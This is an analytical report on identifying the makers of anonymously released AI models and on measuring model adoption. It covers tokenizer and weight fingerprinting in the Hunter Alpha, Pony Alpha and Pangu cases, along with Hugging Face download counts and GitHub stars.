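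The name was also a placeholder. In January, MODEL1 could have been a research model or an experiment that DeepSeek would later drop. The evidence linking it to V4 was its position beside V32 and rumours that V4 was due. Placeholders can last a long time, and Moore Threads' *Source code for mate.flashmla* still had the label MODEL1 after V4 came out under its real name.

DeepSeek could have kept all this private until launch day, as it did with its Ascend code. PaperAgent noticed that one commit removed the words "MODEL1-specific" from a function but kept the settings they described. That could have been ordinary tidying or an attempt to draw less attention, but the old wording remained publicly visible in the commit history.

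A developer could plant a false name to mislead rivals with almost no effort, so analysts should give a name alone little weight, though there is no sign that DeepSeek did this. Working kernels are much harder to fake. The MODEL1 code specified a memory layout down to the byte and included routines for two generations of chip, as well as test scripts that anyone with suitable hardware could run.

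## Hunter Alpha and Pangu Pro MoE: working out who made a model

On 11 March 2026, six weeks before DeepSeek released V4, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Its page didn't name the company that made it. The model was advertised as having a trillion parameters and accepting up to a million tokens of text in a single request, and many developers thought it was V4. A week later Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its model MiMo-V2-Pro.

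The January commits were in DeepSeek's own repository, so it was clear who had published them. Hunter Alpha was a working model released without its developer's name. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE under its own name the previous summer, but a little-known group accused the company of having started from Alibaba's weights.

### Why people thought Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4

*Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, reported that Hunter Alpha's specifications resembled what Chinese media expected of V4, which they thought could launch as early as April. When Reuters journalists questioned Hunter Alpha, its answers described it as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same month that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. It would not name its maker. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer quoted by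 NDTV, called the model's reasoning style "probably the strongest signal" because such a style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a developer trained the model.

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. He had found that it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and appeared to have a different architecture. He still thought the speculation was understandable, given the timing and the advertised features.

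The clues for DeepSeek were mostly accurate observations, but they did little to separate DeepSeek from anyone else. The standard rule for updating on evidence shows why:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if DeepSeek made the model ÷ chance of the clue if somebody else did)

A clue that is about equally likely whether DeepSeek or another laboratory made the model does not help to identify the maker. Other Chinese laboratories, evidently including Xiaomi's, could also build a model with a trillion parameters and a million-token context. Hunter Alpha matched the press reports about V4, but V4-Pro turned out to have 1.6 trillion parameters. The May 2025 cutoff came only from the model's own output, and two companies that collect web pages at about the same time could easily stop in the same month. The expected launch date was a fair reason to consider DeepSeek the most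 likely maker at the start, but it could not then be counted again as a clue.

Reasoning style is harder to dismiss, and Dewhurst was probably right that it reflects training. But laboratories share a lot of training material and published methods. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open-weight models the same 250 factual prompts, recorded which words each model's later layers favoured, and measured how far the lists overlapped. Models with no documented relationship scored 0.22, models adapted from the same base scored 0.39, and models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, though correcting for differences in vocabulary nearly closed the gap between the last two groups. Two models can therefore resemble each other closely without either having come from the other. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's MiMo team, had also worked at DeepSeek and spoke of helping to build R1.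 That more direct link might explain some of the likeness, though nobody seems to have tested it.

A model's behaviour can identify its origin if few other models share that behaviour. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a dispute over a model called Llama3-V, in which investigators asked about rare oracle-bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Llama3-V gave the same modern equivalents as MiniCPM, a Chinese model. Hardly any other model would have known them, so the match was strong evidence of a shared origin. Nobody reported comparable evidence for Hunter Alpha.

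Token handling was the better of Ozkul's two grounds. The code DeepSeek published in January had shown that its next model would have a new architecture, so a genuine V4 would also have looked different from the company's existing systems. A similar architecture would also have proved little, because laboratories borrow from one another. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model from the Beijing company Zhipu that combines the mHC design used in V4 with attention methods from DeepSeek and from Kimi, another Chinese model family.

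The list of suspects was also too narrow. *DistDNA* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their answers, warns that false attribution is a particular danger when the true model is missing from the reference collection. The full Reuters story from before the announcement, reposted by LexisNexis as *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, discusses only whether DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha and never mentions Xiaomi. An analyst who accepted the popular answer would have credited a known laboratory with another strong model and overlooked a new competitor. By September, *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT* (Mehta, 2026) was reporting a claim that a later Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2.6 Pro, was the most capable open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined benchmark score.

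### Pony Alpha and the tokenizer test

A month before Hunter Alpha, outsiders correctly identified another anonymous model, Pony Alpha. It appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* records early guesses that it was DeepSeek V4, xAI's Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude. Two days after the launch, the blogger davedean (2026) traced it to Zhipu's GLM family in *Identifying Pony Alpha*. Three days after that, Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system.

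davedean's method relies on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers tend to have their own tokenizers and keep them for years. One might store "elephant" as a single token while another splits it into four pieces. OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request uses, so an outsider can send "hello", then "hello elephant", and subtract. The subtraction matters because the service may add hidden instructions to every request, and these cancel out. The outsider then runs the same words through the tokenizers that developers have published on Hugging Face and looks for one that gives the same counts.

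Pony Alpha's token counts matched those of the GLM-4 tokenizer on 16 of 17 test strings, compared with 11 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 10 each for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. These totals understate GLM-4's lead because six of the strings, including "Hello, world!" and a run of ten letter a's, gave the same count under all four tokenizers. On two strings, only GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha. One was a 15-digit number, which Pony Alpha split into nine tokens. The other was a pair of control markers that GLM models use internally, which Pony Alpha read as two tokens and the other three tokenizers read as six or eight.

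The only mismatch was a string of three emoji, for which Pony Alpha used seven tokens and GLM-4 used nine. davedean took this as a sign of a small update, and hence of a newer model. That was reasonable, but the mismatch should still have lowered confidence slightly. The test also identifies only a family of tokenizers, and davedean relied on news that Zhipu planned to release GLM-5 in February to get from "GLM" to "GLM-5". A tokenizer doesn't establish who trained a model either, since another company could start from Zhipu's published weights and keep the vocabulary.

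The same approach worked in August on Ox Alpha, a free model that topped OpenRouter's usage chart. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* describes how the research firm CTGT compared token counts on 11 probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji, and found that all 11 matched the vocabulary of Zhipu's GLM-5 series. Ox Alpha also returned a distinctive error message that Zhipu's own servers produce. Its temperature, a setting for how random the output is, could not go above 1.0, which ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. Two days after CTGT published its findings, Zhipu confirmed that the model was its own. It was GLM-5.3-Flash.

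A wrong attribution can persist even after another company has claimed the model. Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha, but five months later *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* listed DeepSeek as a possible maker of Ox Alpha, then still anonymous, partly because of "V4's similar 'Hunter Alpha' debut".

### Why developers release models without a name

A developer that releases a model anonymously gets examples of real work to learn from and opinions that don't depend on its reputation. According to OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page, the provider logs every prompt and answer and may use them to improve the model. By Xiaomi's count, users put more than a trillion tokens through the model. The developer can also see how the model performs before deciding whether to claim it, much as developers can test versions privately on Arena.

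Publicity is another motive, and probably a strong one for Chinese companies that want customers abroad. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), argues that foreign developers know DeepSeek and Qwen but have merely heard of most other Chinese teams. It suggests they might ignore a release under a lesser-known team's name but still click on a free model with a mysterious one. Its other examples from 2026 include Elephant Alpha, which came from Ant Group in April, and HappyHorse, a video model that reached first place in a blind-voting contest that month before Alibaba claimed it. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had all tested models anonymously on OpenRouter before Chinese companies took up the practice.

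Analysts can test an unannounced model for a few days before its maker announces it. They had five days with Pony Alpha, seven with Hunter Alpha and six with Ox Alpha. That is much less warning than the three months DeepSeek's code gave, but analysts could put questions to these models, which they could not do with the code. CTGT, for example, gave Ox Alpha matched pairs of politically sensitive and neutral prompts. It found that the model answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would, but was as restricted as DeepSeek V4 Flash on Xi Jinping personally. Analysts can run such tests without knowing who made the model and add the name later.

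The access has drawbacks. Anyone who sends questions from a held-out benchmark to a provider that logs prompts has given those questions to an unknown developer, who could train on them. Terms vary, though, and the Chinese outlet AI前线 reports in *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* that the coding service OpenCode promised not to retain data from Union Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared in September. OpenRouter described Union Alpha as offering "frontier-level performance" but published no test scores. Testers don't have the weights, so they can't verify the advertised parameter count, and the provider can change or withdraw the model at any time. Results from a test build may not hold for the finished product.

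### The allegation against Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper claimed that Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a conventional model with about a fifth as many parameters. It proposed that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer builds a larger mixture-of-experts model from the weights of a smaller model and then trains it further.

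Both models' weights were available, so Yoon and colleagues could compare the numbers inside them and did not have to rely on answers. Each layer of such a model contains four large tables of numbers that control attention, known as the query, key, value and output matrices. The method has three steps:

1. For each matrix in each layer, calculate the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers spread around their average.
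2. Put the results in order from the first layer to the last, which gives four curves per model, and rescale each curve to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. Calculate the correlation between the matching curves of two models. A value of 1 means that the curves have the same shape, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

The idea is that further training changes individual numbers but largely preserves the shape of the curves. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B for the four matrices were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the dozen models in the paper fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also tried the method on models with a known parent, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller model. Its curves stayed very similar to its parent's. The feed-forward parts of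 Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, which do much of the processing between attention steps, also looked alike.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the lab said it had developed Pangu independently and had not further trained another company's model. The lab also called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. This does not concede that Pangu was derived from Qwen, because a company can reuse published code and still train its own weights. According to an article by Efficient Ops, Huawei also argued that Pangu grouped its experts in a novel way. That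 doesn't settle whether Pangu was derived from Qwen, since upcycling changes the architecture by definition.

### How good the weight evidence is

The correlation is suggestive, but the method reduces billions of weights to only four curves with one point per layer. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, so the points are not fully independent, and a high correlation is more likely to arise by chance than it appears. The comparison group was also small, and correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's average.

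A more serious difficulty is that, according to Yoon and colleagues, the curves reflect a model's architecture and training procedure as well as its ancestry. Two laboratories that used similar attention designs, data and settings might then get similar curves independently. Zhang and Goldstein provide some evidence for this possibility. They trained small models from different random starting points and found that those trained on the same data could develop similar attention features without substantially correlated weights. The best control would be several models with the same attention dimensions as Qwen2.5-14B, trained from scratch by other people, but Yoon and colleagues did not include such a group.

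However, the method has done well on known cases. Zhang and Goldstein report that it was right 99.6% of the time on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. They also note that the benchmark omits some kinds of model, such as very large ones, and that the method gives a similarity score but not a proper probability that the match arose by chance.

Their own method does give one. It starts with the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. When two models have a common origin, the columns of their tables usually still line up after long separate training, whereas models with independent random starts have no reason to agree. The method takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain, finds the best way to match the columns, and calculates

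p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here *p* is the probability that unrelated models would match this well, *n* is the number of columns, and *c* measures the match, up to a maximum of *n*. The factor *n*! accounts for the number of orderings the method could have chosen from.

One of their experiments bears directly on Pangu, whose tokenizer differs from Qwen's. They discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model with 896 columns and trained the model further with another developer's tokenizer. With that many columns, *c* has to exceed about 102 before the formula gives any evidence of a link. It was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens and 325.9 after 12 billion, when *p* was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰. The new table had aligned with the rest of the old model, so a model's origin can still be detectable after a change of tokenizer.

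Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin" in a comparison of 25 models. They say their method can supply evidence of copying but is not meant for direct accusations.

### Where the dispute stands

HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub within days, though The Decoder found an archived copy still available. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, still described the affair as a dispute in which no neutral party had been able to rerun the calculations. They write that people argued for days over the figure of 0.927 until somebody compared it with the usual range for unrelated models.

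They responded with a tool that lets anyone repeat such a comparison. It reads samples of a model's weights from Hugging Face, combines the attention curves with three other measures, and prints the results for unrelated models next to each score. It identified the right parent for all 13 models with documented parents and made no false match among 107 difficult unrelated pairs. Even so, it reports at most that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. A determined developer could disguise copied weights by rearranging them, and no comparison of weights can detect a model trained on a rival's outputs, because the two models share no weights.

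Yoon and colleagues went much further, writing of possible fabrication in Huawei's technical report and suggesting that the model's main contributors probably knew of misconduct. Neither follows from a correlation. *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, by dworks, relays a separate GitHub document whose anonymous writer claims to be a member of the Pangu team and accuses another Huawei team of renaming Qwen and DeepSeek models. Because the writer is anonymous, the document adds little that an outsider can rely on. The evidence makes a shared origin a serious possibility, and probably more likely than it would have seemed without the paper, but does not prove one. Huawei could do a lot to settle the matter by releasing copies of the model from early in its training, which would show whether it began from random numbers or from something close to Qwen.

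### What a borrowed starting point would change

Who trained Pangu's first weights matters to an analyst assessing what Huawei can do, even though it might not matter to a customer choosing a model. If Pangu was upcycled from an Alibaba model, its test scores partly measure Alibaba's work. The scores would show that Huawei can adapt and extend a strong model, but they would be much weaker evidence that it can gather the data, choose the design and train a new model from scratch.

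The claim about Ascend chips would also be weaker, but it would still have some support. Yoon and colleagues cite Huawei's figure of 13 trillion training tokens for Pangu. If Huawei did that much training on its own chips, it was a very large job, whatever weights it started from. But Huawei would not have used those chips for the training that produced Qwen, so "built entirely on Ascend" would be untrue.

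Misattributing a model also distorts the count of capable developers. Anyone who credited Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek counted one developer too few. If Pangu did come from Qwen, anyone who treated it as independent evidence of Chinese training ability counted Alibaba's achievement twice. Model hubs offer limited help with this. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model.

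## Qwen on Hugging Face: what download counts measure

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In August 2026 Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compared this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta and called Qwen "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model". But the Google and Meta figures came from Hugging Face and covered 2026 so far, while the Qwen figure came from Alibaba, and Rai does not explain how the company counted.

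A tiny model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, more than twice as often as Google's and Meta's models combined. The figure comes from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. The model turns text into lists of numbers that software can search. It cannot generate text, and nobody considers it one of the world's best AI models.

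### What counts as a download

Hugging Face counts a download as a request for one file, normally config.json. It counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only its metadata. Programs often send a HEAD request to check that a stored copy is current. A developer who starts the same program 20 times in an afternoon can therefore add 20 downloads without fetching the model again.

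The public count does not merge one user's repeated requests. For datasets, Hugging Face treats everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Hugging Face warns that it has not removed repeats by the same user from the daily figures that organisations can export, and it sells counts of unique downloaders as an add-on to a business plan. All-time totals can also fall from one day to the next, as users discussed in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. They listed possible causes, such as a new bot filter or a fault in the statistics, but only Hugging Face could have confirmed which was right.

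Many download requests come from automated tests. The developers of vLLM, a shared program for running open-weight models, test their software whenever they change it. The tests load OPT-125M, an old Meta model that loads quickly because it has only 125 million parameters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a model that software keeps downloading although hardly anyone uses it. Each test run can add to the download count even if nobody reads the model's output. Lambert and Brand suspect that small models with unusual architectures get extra downloads because testers use one of them to represent every model of the same design.

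A download count can be far too high even when no one is trying to mislead. People can also inflate popularity on purpose, and even buy it.

### Why China's share is 17% in one count and 41% in another

Several of Longpre's co-authors worked at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They tried to bring the count closer to real use by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. They also left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which reduced the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but kept 97.6% of downloads. Their main results count only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time, because old software keeps loading old models automatically.

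The age limit also removes old models that people still choose to use. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore repeats the analysis with no limit and with a six-month limit. Models from before 2023 account for a much larger share of downloads in later years when there is no limit. Under the six-month limit, the main trends remain and the recent shifts look sharper.

Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated individual users had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%. Many of these uploaders had not trained a model from scratch. Three accounts that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together had more than 22% of downloads. A download of lmstudio-community's compressed copy of a Qwen model counts toward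 lmstudio-community's share, so the 17.1% includes only downloads from Chinese developers' own pages.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand asked more narrowly which language models developers were adopting. They tracked about 1,500 prominent models that write text, all released since ChatGPT, and left out image generators and search models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered. They counted downloads of these models regardless of age, including repeated requests. By this count, Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

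The exact date of that crossover is uncertain because the method changed in the same month. Up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand used monthly Hugging Face figures for six large developers and filtered out unusual spikes. After that, they took their own daily readings for all developers and left the spikes in. The later lead is more certain because they have treated both countries' downloads the same way since August 2025.

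Most of China's lead comes from one company's Qwen models, which account for 942 million of the country's 1.15 billion downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than half the 476 million for Meta's Llama.

In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads over the past year, but it did not say which models or requests it had included. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share for the same period as 36.5%. The 41% probably covers new models of every type and includes repeated requests. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes an earlier chart of 2025 downloads as covering models less than a year old. Longpre's team runs a public dashboard that uses the site's ordinary counts, which include repeated requests. A table in The Decoder's *China wins the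 open model race*, apparently taken from that dashboard, gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. These shares are much closer to Hugging Face's figures than to those in Longpre's paper.

| Count | Models included | Repeated requests | China | US | China's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | All types, under a year old | One per user, model and day | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
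| Hugging Face, Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | Probably all types, under a year old | Probably all counted | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Table in The Decoder, 2025 | All types, under a year old | Probably all counted | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand, Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | About 1,500 language models, any age | All counted, early spikes removed | 56% | 35% | 61% |

China's share of downloads ranges from 17% to 56%, but its share of the combined Chinese and American total ranges only from 52% to 61%. The estimates therefore differ mainly in how much they credit to everyone else. Individual users and online groups have 57.6% of downloads in Longpre's paper and 21.1% in The Decoder's table, while Lambert and Brand leave out most of these users' and groups' uploads. Hugging Face may also have credited adapted models to the original developer's country, as it did in a related chart of popular new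 models, which would have raised both the Chinese and American shares.

Repeated requests greatly affect the totals. The Decoder's table implies about 6.1 billion downloads in one year, while Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion in five years.

Automated downloads also seem to affect how the Chinese developers rank. In Longpre's count, DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128 million even by January 2026. The two studies cover different models and periods, which may explain some of the reversal. Automated systems could also have requested small Qwen models repeatedly, while most people who wanted to try DeepSeek's R1 downloaded it once or twice.

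The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited the 41% when he told CNBC that China was winning the AI race. The figure gives some support to his narrower claim that Chinese companies are ahead in open models, though the lead is small, at 41% to 36.5%. It cannot support a claim about AI as a whole, because Hugging Face's download counts exclude closed models.

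### Small models get most of the downloads

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. These models need little computing power, and many can run on a laptop. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, while all the open models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI had 32.8 million combined. Some of Moonshot's Kimi models have a trillion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model is very unlikely to match them on hard problems, and its popularity is not evidence that it can.

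The imbalance is even greater across all of Hugging Face. According to The AI Wire's summary of the August 2026 report, models with under a billion parameters have received 83% of all downloads to date, and models with over 100 billion have received 1%. Only 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 dated from 2022 and none were published in 2026, so an analyst using that list to follow the frontier would have missed all of this year's models.

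Small models account for more downloads partly because developers publish far more of them than large ones. Hugging Face tried to allow for this in its March report by comparing only the ten most popular models in each size range. Among those, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with over 100 billion.

Downloads and likes rank models differently, though they should roughly agree if both reflected a model's quality. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. They call this a moderate association. It might have been higher if both measures had covered the same period, but downloads covered 30 days and likes covered each model's whole history. The study also left out models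 with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed its age and size filters. Still, the rankings also differ at the top, with only one model appearing in both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in Hugging Face's August report.

### Comparing models of the same size

Lambert and Brand developed the Relative Adoption Metric to stop small models from dominating every comparison. They divide models into seven size classes and compare each one with others in its class at the same age:

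relative adoption = the model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its class *t* days after release

A score above 1 means the model is doing better than the tenth-ranked model did at the same age. The score uses the tenth-ranked model as its baseline because one runaway success can greatly distort an average.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 21.5 million downloads 180 days after release. The tenth-ranked model in its class had about 1.06 million at the same age, so GPT-OSS scored 20.3. DeepSeek-V3.2, in the class for models with over 250 billion parameters, had 648,000 downloads 90 days after release and scored 0.59. Lambert and Brand take results like these as a sign that some American models remain relatively popular, despite Qwen's lead in total downloads.

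The metric corrects for size, but GPT-OSS's score is probably inflated because its class had few strong recent competitors. Four of the other nine models in the top ten were Mistral models from 2024. The metric also compares models at the same age rather than in the same year. Total downloads in the study grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a recent model can easily beat the early count of an older one. V3.2's low score is more striking given this advantage.

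V3.2's low score did not last. The same report lists it with 16 million downloads on 23 May 2026, when it was less than six months old, making it the fourth most downloaded model in its class. Unless one of the figures is wrong, its total rose about 25-fold in under three months. A large service may have started to load it automatically, or many companies may have adopted it at once, but the download count doesn't show which happened. Downloads presumably grew far more than the model's usefulness did over that period.

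DeepSeek's other models also show how little the metric depends on capability. DeepSeek OCR, a model with 3 billion parameters that reads text from images of documents, scored 15.5 two weeks after release, compared with 0.55 at the same age for V3.2, the company's flagship. Lambert and Brand find that the best open Chinese model has stayed ahead of the best open American one on Arena and the Artificial Analysis index since late 2024, despite GPT-OSS's high adoption score.

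### Derivatives

Making a derivative usually takes more effort than requesting a file, so derivatives should be better evidence that people find a model useful. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data came from Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share was 11%. Chinese models together had 70%, so almost all of China's share came from Qwen.

The number of Qwen derivatives depends heavily on the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the name. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, or 2.6 times Meta's number. That same month Alibaba told Bloomberg there were more than 300,000.

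Many derivatives are format conversions that add nothing to the original model. The August report found 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers, only 54 of them published by Qwen itself. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies. They also require a derivative to have more than five downloads, but this threshold is easy to meet because a download is only a request.

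Lambert and Brand report that a burst of spam got past this filter in June 2024 and caused a spike in Qwen derivatives. Elsewhere in the report, they write that Qwen became the leading base model "as early as June 2024", a date that seems to be based on that spike. But they also date the real start of Qwen's rise to September 2024, when Qwen2.5 was released, and say that Meta's lead in derivatives peaked in the second half of that year.

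The later growth is much harder to dismiss, because people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, not only after big releases. This is reasonable evidence that Qwen's models are good for their size, since developers with a free choice have little reason to start from a bad model. But developers also want a permissive licence, regular updates and a choice of sizes, and Qwen offers all three. A stronger model that needs many expensive chips may have far fewer derivatives because few people can afford to adapt it.

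### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, the service that carried Hunter Alpha, can show how much people use a model after choosing it, because it counts the tokens that models process. A test that loads a model without prompting it adds nothing to that count. In data the company shared with Lambert and Brand, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

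The leading Chinese developers on OpenRouter differed from those on Hugging Face. DeepSeek had 31.1% of tokens in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a model released the month before, which was not downloaded on a comparable scale. Token counts can therefore reveal a new competitor sooner than download counts can. They also give more weight to large models, because people who can't run a large model can still pay a service to run it.

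These shares are based on OpenRouter's figures for only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's fall from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025 means that none of its models made the top ten, but people may still have been using them. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they thought that its users and selection of models were too limited, and that it favoured models not available through other services. Price also affects usage. Ox Alpha, for example, topped OpenRouter's usage chart while it was free.

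### What the counts miss

Hugging Face's download counts exclude other sites, including ModelScope. This matters most when measuring use inside China, where Hugging Face is generally blocked and ModelScope is an obvious alternative. The counts are therefore probably a much better measure of the adoption of Chinese models abroad than at home. They could understate the adoption of a model that Chinese companies use heavily but foreigners ignore.

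Download counts also miss most use of stored copies. A cloud company can download a model once and then run it for millions of customers, and Lambert and Brand note that such a deployment may count as a single download. A hobbyist's badly written script, by contrast, might add hundreds of downloads. The error is probably worst for the largest models, since most people use those through a service.

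According to The AI Wire's summary, coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) now call Hugging Face directly, and Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8% of agent traffic in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. If agents also choose which models to load, a change to one popular agent could move the download figures even if no person's opinion of a model had changed.

### What the trend is a trend in

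Lambert and Brand accept most of these criticisms but argue, with good reason, that the other available data show the same trend as downloads. Downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter tokens all moved towards Chinese models during 2025, and Longpre and colleagues found China slightly ahead even after removing repeated requests. It is hard to think of a single error that would produce all four results. Automated tests, for instance, might inflate Qwen's downloads but would not increase paid use of DeepSeek.

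The four results are not fully independent, because three come from Hugging Face and anyone who makes a derivative normally downloads the original first. The four agree much more closely on the direction of the change than on its size or on whether Qwen or DeepSeek contributed more to it.

Chinese models make up a growing share of the open-weight models that developers, mostly outside China, download, adapt and run. That matters to anyone worried about dependence on Chinese software, or about American companies losing influence over the tools other people build with. But it is weak evidence of whether China's best model is close to the frontier, because none of these counts include closed models. Alibaba's closed models add nothing to its total, and a better closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic would not reduce it. The revised *Economies of Open Intelligence* cautions against treating a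 country's download share as a direct measure of its geopolitical strength.

Downloads also lagged behind the change in capability. China's cumulative downloads did not pass America's until about seven months after V3 put China's open models ahead on Arena. Part of the delay arose because the totals were cumulative, so China first had to close a gap that was still 80 million in March 2025. China must have led in new downloads for some time before July, and an analyst who followed the monthly figures would have noticed sooner.

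## GitHub stars and project counts, and how popularity is bought

GitHub hosted about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, and several institutions sort such projects by country to see where people are building AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, treats projects with at least ten stars as the more visible ones. It places 31.7% of these 206,880 projects in the United States and 11.0% in China. These shares therefore depend on star counts, which anyone can raise with a click and sellers will raise for a few dollars.

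### How a project gets a country

How China compares with the United States depends heavily on how many stars a project needs to be counted. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave shares of all AI projects, starred or not. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, counted only openly licensed AI repositories with at least 1,000 stars.

| Projects included | Source | US | China | China relative to the US |
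|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI projects, 2024 | Stanford HAI | 23.4% | 2.1% | 9% |
| At least 10 stars, 2025 | Stanford HAI | 31.7% | 11.0% | 35% |
| At least 1,000 stars and an open licence, to May 2025 | OpenUK | 1,068 | 601 | 56% |

India, by contrast, had 19.9% of all AI projects in 2024 but 5.2% of those with ten or more stars in 2025, and only 55 repositories in OpenUK's count. One explanation is that many Indian projects are coursework or practice, while Chinese developers who publish on GitHub are more often looking for foreign users.

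The rows differ in how Stanford HAI located projects as well as in the threshold. For the 2025 edition, it used IP addresses, which show roughly where a computer connects to the internet. Many people in China use VPNs, which route their traffic through another country, so this method often put their projects in the wrong place. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI switched to the location on the user's profile for China and Hong Kong and kept IP addresses for everyone else.

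The total number of stars on Chinese AI projects then rose from 3.67 million to 9.00 million in a single year. To gain that many, Chinese projects would have had to collect 29% of the 18.2 million stars that AI projects worldwide gained in 2025, yet even on the new figures they hold only 13% of the accumulated total. Much of the jump presumably came from the new method. VPNs would hardly explain the 38% fall in India's total over the same year, so something else in the data probably changed too. A chart combining the two editions would show a Chinese surge that may mostly reflect changes in how stars were counted.

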